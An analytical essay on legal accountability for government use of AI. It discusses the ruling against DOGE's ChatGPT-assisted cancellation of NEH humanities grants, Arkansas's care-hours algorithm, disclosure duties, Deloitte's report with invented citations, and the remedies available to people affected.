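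In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge McMahon (2026) describes how far this departed from normal practice. Outside experts, NEH staff and a national council normally review an application before the agency's chair decides on it. A senior official with about two decades at NEH could remember only a couple of cancelled grants, all involving grantees who had broken the terms.

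In early 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated each grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable". In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the president's executive office. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and made a list called "Craziest Grants".

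Fox then turned to the grants that NEH staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted short descriptions from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. He gave no definition of DEI and later admitted that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. He and Cavanaugh didn't read the grant applications.

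The words "at all" made it very easy for a grant to fail. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, an edition of ancient Roman laws, and the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany. A whaling museum's grant failed because the museum wanted its new exhibition to be "inclusive". Without a definition, there was no agreed right answer to compare the labels with, so nobody could calculate an error rate.

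NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received lists that combined these answers with his staff's ratings. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written some of the reasons. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare grants whose stated reason showed no link to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. Fox sent the cancellation letters under McDonald's name from an address outside NEH. One version referred to the president's agenda and mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT.

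Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, including those for the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. Of the cancelled grants, 1,057 carried the DEI label. The others had no such label, and the plaintiffs argued that the government had cancelled them because they came from the previous administration.

### The grounds of the ruling

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs without a trial, because she found no real dispute about the important facts. She held the cancellations unlawful on three grounds:

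- **Lack of authority.** Congress gave power over NEH grants to the agency's chair and gave none to DOGE. The president can't create that power by executive order. McDonald testified that he had been the final decision-maker, but McMahon found that the documents overwhelmingly contradicted him.
- **Freedom of speech.** The government can choose its own message, and Congress can limit what public money pays for. But NEH grants support the work of private scholars and writers, so officials can't cancel them because they dislike the viewpoint. It made no difference whether the DEI label was accurate, since DOGE acted on what it believed the projects expressed.
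- **Equal protection.** The Constitution restricts the government's use of race, sex and similar characteristics. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) quotes the finding that DOGE "blatantly used" such characteristics to select grants.

The equal protection ground relied on ChatGPT's wording. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, gives the example of a film about the Colfax Massacre, the killing of Black citizens in Louisiana in 1873. In ChatGPT's output, the reason for the label was the massacre's effect on Black civil rights. For a book, the reason was that it "explores a Black-led project". Ascher notes that such open evidence of discrimination is extremely rare in constitutional cases.

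It exists only because Fox kept the prompts and answers. After this case, an agency that wanted to hide its motives could stop keeping such records, which is a good reason for the law to require agencies to keep them.

### The defence that ChatGPT had made the classification

The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. In Bovens's terms, the government was pointing to an actor that no forum can hold to account. McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers, so the classifications were the government's own. She said lawyers who submit citations invented by ChatGPT could blame it too, but most apologise and accept their punishment.

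She also relied on the fact that neither Fox nor the government could name one grant that he had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT. A lack of overrides proves little on its own, but the two men also hadn't read the applications and many of the reasons made no sense, so it was good evidence that nobody had checked.

McDonald resembles the person in a moral crumple zone, since the letters carried his name but he hadn't controlled the decisions. The comparison isn't perfect, because the law gave him the power to refuse and he let DOGE use his name. McMahon called his name a "fig leaf" and looked at who had made the decisions in practice. Her approach protects people affected by AI better than a rule that considers only who signed.

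### What the case doesn't settle

The cancellations would probably have been unlawful even without AI. If Fox had read every application and applied a careful definition of DEI, DOGE would still have lacked authority, and he would still have been selecting projects by viewpoint. The ruling therefore doesn't bar officials from using ChatGPT to classify grants, or set a standard for how accurate a tool has to be.

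The plaintiffs had also argued that the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious", the usual American test of whether an agency reasoned properly. McMahon didn't rule on that claim, because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on her power to hear such claims about grants and the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds.

Suppose instead that NEH's chair used an AI system to find grantees whose financial reports were overdue, and that staff checked each flagged grant against the file and contacted the grantee before the chair made a decision. None of the three grounds would obviously apply. A court would have to consider how thorough the staff's check had to be. McMahon's opinion is little help on that question because DOGE's staff hardly checked anything.

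Ascher thinks agencies can use language models to review research, find weaknesses in a draft and set out competing views. He would limit their use to tasks where accountable officials can meaningfully check the result. This is sensible advice, but the court didn't make it a rule.

A single trial court's decision doesn't bind other judges either. The government normally has 60 days to appeal. Ascher's article appeared on 2 July, a few days before that period would have ended, and mentions no appeal.

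### Arbitrary and capricious review

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most US federal agencies, requires courts to set aside decisions that are arbitrary and capricious. The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned a rule that new cars must have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency dropped the rule after learning that most carmakers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court held that the agency should have considered requiring airbags instead.

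Under *State Farm*, an agency has to examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. It fails this test if it relies on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Judges review the reasons the agency gave at the time, not whether they would have made the same choice. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) added that an agency's stated reasons must be genuine.

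How these tests apply to AI is largely unsettled, but they suggest what an agency should be able to show when an output shaped its reasoning:

- what it asked the system, and why the statute makes that question relevant
- what information the system received, and whether that was enough to answer the question
- how well the system answers questions of this kind
- why the official accepted the output, and how they dealt with evidence against it
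- the prompt, the model version and the output, saved at the time

DOGE's use of ChatGPT would probably have failed nearly all of these. The statute even directs NEH to pay particular attention to traditionally underrepresented groups, so DOGE treated something Congress had asked for as a defect.

The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* doubts that any agency can meet such a standard with a commercial model. Nobody can be sure which factors the model used, and its explanation may not give the real reason for its answer. The vendor may keep the training data secret, and that data probably includes racist posts from social media. The article argues that if the model used an improper factor, an agency that relied on the model used it too.

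This argument is too broad. Racist text in the training data doesn't mean that race affected a particular output, and an agency can test whether it did by swapping names, as the researchers did in the Los Angeles court trial. Such a test can miss indirect effects, for instance through a person's postcode. But the argument does show why an agency can't defend itself by saying it doesn't know what the model considered.

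The same article points out that courts can't read officials' minds either, so they check whether agencies followed proper procedures. It argues that this probably wouldn't work as well for AI, because officials, unlike AI systems, swear an oath and have legal protection if they report wrongdoing. Caputo takes the opposite view in arguing for deference to audits. He has the stronger case on technical questions, since a court can learn more from a well-designed test of a model than from an official's oath. The procedures that matter for choosing goals are still the ones that govern people.

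### The Arkansas care-hours litigation

Arkansas pays for care workers to help disabled people on low incomes at home. Until 2016, nurses assessed each person and used their judgement to set the hours of care. The state's Department of Human Services then switched to an algorithm. A nurse still asked the questions, but the algorithm used the answers to place the person in a category that largely determined the hours.

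Colin Lecher's 2018 report for The Verge, *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*, describes a woman with cerebral palsy whose care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition hadn't improved. When patients asked for a reason, nurses told them the computer had decided. Health researchers had designed the method, a software company had coded it, and the state had adopted it. The litigation revealed that the company had used a version that left out diabetes, and that the system also handled cerebral palsy wrongly. These mistakes affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours.

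The case illustrates the *State Farm* tests well, although the state court didn't decide it on that basis. A category number doesn't explain why someone with the same disability now needs 24 fewer hours of help. Leaving out diabetes ignores an important part of the problem. The Regulatory Review gives the example of an amputee who lost care because the system recorded no "foot problems", an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

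In 2018 a state judge stopped the department from using the algorithm because the department hadn't properly notified the public before adopting it. A judge can rule on notice without understanding the algorithm, but an agency that loses on this ground can give proper notice and adopt the same algorithm again.

### AI use that challengers can't detect

The Arkansas patients at least knew that a computer was involved. Bridget Dooling, the administrative law scholar who commented on the Department of Transportation's drafting plans, argues that people affected by a regulation often won't know that AI was used (Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026, reproduces her article's abstract). They can't challenge a regulation over an agency's misuse of AI unless they know the agency used it. But agencies don't say which regulations they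 drafted with AI, and readers can't reliably recognise AI-generated text.

Courts make this harder through the presumption of regularity, the assumption that officials did their jobs properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. A challenger needs such evidence to overcome the presumption but may need a court order to get it. Dooling thinks this secrecy may have been tolerable when people could assume that agencies controlled the writing of their own rules. She thinks AI destroys that assumption, which contractors had already weakened.

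The humanities case shows how much work it can take to uncover the use of AI. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the record of its decision, and none of them mentioned AI. In December 2025, seven months after the first lawsuit, McMahon found this record incomplete and allowed the plaintiffs to demand more documents. The government then produced about 3,700 more, which revealed the use of ChatGPT. Large organisations with determined lawyers could pursue the case for a year, but a scholar who had lost a $6,000 summer grant probably couldn't have done so alone.

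A court may treat the use of software as irrelevant even when a challenger raises it. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian man challenged the refusal of a work permit partly because the immigration department used Chinook, a tool that helps officers process applications in bulk. The Federal Court replied that an officer had made the decision, and that it would judge the decision's reasonableness whether or not AI had contributed.

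That approach works when the reasons are visibly bad. If a regulation cites a study that doesn't exist, a court can strike it down without knowing who or what invented the citation. The approach works much less well when AI has written a convincing justification that nobody at the agency relied on, because it looks the same as a genuine justification.

### Disclosure and its critics

Several kinds of disclosure could help. An agency could label its use of AI so that people know to ask about it. It could save a log of prompts and outputs so that a court can reconstruct what happened. It could also explain to the affected person which facts led to the result.

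European courts have gone furthest in requiring explanations. In 2017 the Dutch Council of State ruled on AERIUS, software that calculates how much nitrogen from farms and other projects reaches protected nature areas. It held that the government had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the software without waiting for a request, because people otherwise couldn't check decisions based on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a customer who couldn't get a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used her data. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough. The case concerned a private company, but the same GDPR right applies to public bodies.

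One objection to labels is that if officials use AI to correct spelling and search for documents, nearly every decision will soon carry one and readers will ignore them. A rule could avoid this by covering only uses that affect the content of a decision, such as proposing reasons, summarising evidence or ranking cases. Some agencies would interpret the rule in their own favour, but a false statement about their use of AI would at least give a challenger something specific to contest.

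Officials also need some privacy while they work out a decision. US law generally lets agencies keep early drafts private so that staff can discuss bad ideas freely. An official who asks a model for the best arguments against a new rule is doing something useful but might stop if every prompt became public. That is a good reason not to publish all prompts, but agencies could still save them so that a judge can read them privately when there are grounds to think the stated reasons for a decision aren't the real ones.

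Vendors object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. The Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a company making this objection must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the affected person may see.

The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure may put honest agencies at a disadvantage, because admitting AI use gives opponents a reason to sue, while an agency that hides it may never be challenged. Voluntary disclosure would therefore probably fail. A legal duty to disclose would work better if courts gave less benefit of the doubt to agencies that had concealed AI use, though someone would still have to discover the concealment. Random audits of drafting files could uncover some of it without waiting for a lawsuit.

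A reasonable rule would require agencies to tell people whenever AI contributed to the substance of a decision about them. For regulations, the agency could describe in a paragraph which tasks AI performed and keep the full log for a court to review. These measures would let people begin to question the analysis, though they would not show whether it was any good.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

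A public body may also be unaware that its contractor used AI. Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about 440,000 Australian dollars to review the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises job seekers who don't meet their obligations. The department published the report in 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment about Robodebt.

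In October 2025 the department published a corrected version with 127 references, down from 141. The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on GPT-4o, which the original hadn't mentioned. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee but didn't publicly confirm that AI had caused the errors. The department said the report's findings and recommendations hadn't changed.

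The department could impose a consequence on Deloitte because it was Deloitte's client. Job seekers affected by the system had no such power, and the department was still responsible to them. The tool also ran on the department's cloud account, so the department can't easily claim that the use of AI was entirely Deloitte's business.

A partial refund is a weak penalty if few people check references. Suppose, for illustration, that a consultancy saves 60,000 dollars by skipping the checks, and has a 20% chance of being caught and having to repay 100,000. The expected repayment is 20,000 dollars, so the consultancy gains 40,000 on average unless the damage to its reputation costs more than that. A public body should therefore probably check a random sample of citations before it pays. It could also require contractors to disclose AI use, keep their logs and help defend the work in court.

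The unchanged findings aren't very reassuring. If a report's conclusions stay the same after it loses 14 of its references, either those references weren't supporting anything or the conclusions now have less support.

### What a successful challenge can achieve

A person who wins a challenge may get one or more of four remedies.

| Remedy | What it does | What it may leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
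| Annulment | Removes the decision's legal effect | Lost time and money |
| Reconsideration | Requires a new decision | The same tool may influence the new decision |
| Individual redress | Restores a benefit or pays compensation | Other people with the same problem |
| Correction of the system | Fixes or withdraws the tool and reopens past cases | Harm that people have already suffered |

McMahon's main remedy was to annul the grant cancellations. She ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters and barred it from ending the same grants again on the same or similar grounds. The plaintiffs called this a "complete victory", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, but the order didn't require the government to pay the grants immediately. Claims for money under a federal contract generally belong in a different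 court, so grantees may have to sue again. Katalin Balog, a philosopher, had a grant for 2025 that required her to take leave from teaching, and the ruling came more than four months after that year ended.

Courts often prefer to send a decision back for reconsideration, because this leaves it with the body that Congress or parliament chose. The agency may then reach the same result with better reasons, which is legitimate if it has really reconsidered. But Broughel warned that AI can improve the reasons without improving the decision. The new official should therefore start from the original evidence, and the agency shouldn't use the tool again until someone has fixed the fault.

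Compensation matters most when a wrong decision causes further losses. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud automatically. A later state review of about 22,000 of these findings concluded that 93% were wrong. By then, some people had already lost wages or tax refunds, and annulling the findings couldn't undo all the harm that followed. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that victims could seek damages, and Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement.

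All of these remedies can miss people who never complain. If a coding error wrongly cuts care for 600 people, and 30 of them appeal and 27 win, the other 573 still get too little care. The agency could report that it corrected 90% of the cases it reviewed, even though it corrected fewer than 5% of its mistakes.

Automation can make it easier for a court to help everyone affected at once. McMahon let the grantees sue as a group because DOGE had put them all through one process, so she didn't have to examine each project. She also ordered the government to notify every affected grantee. A court that finds a fault in an AI tool could order the agency to identify everyone whose result the fault may have affected, decide their cases again and notify them. The agency can do this quickly only if it has kept the original inputs and knows which version of the tool produced each result. Otherwise it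 may have to reassess all its clients, including those whose results were right.
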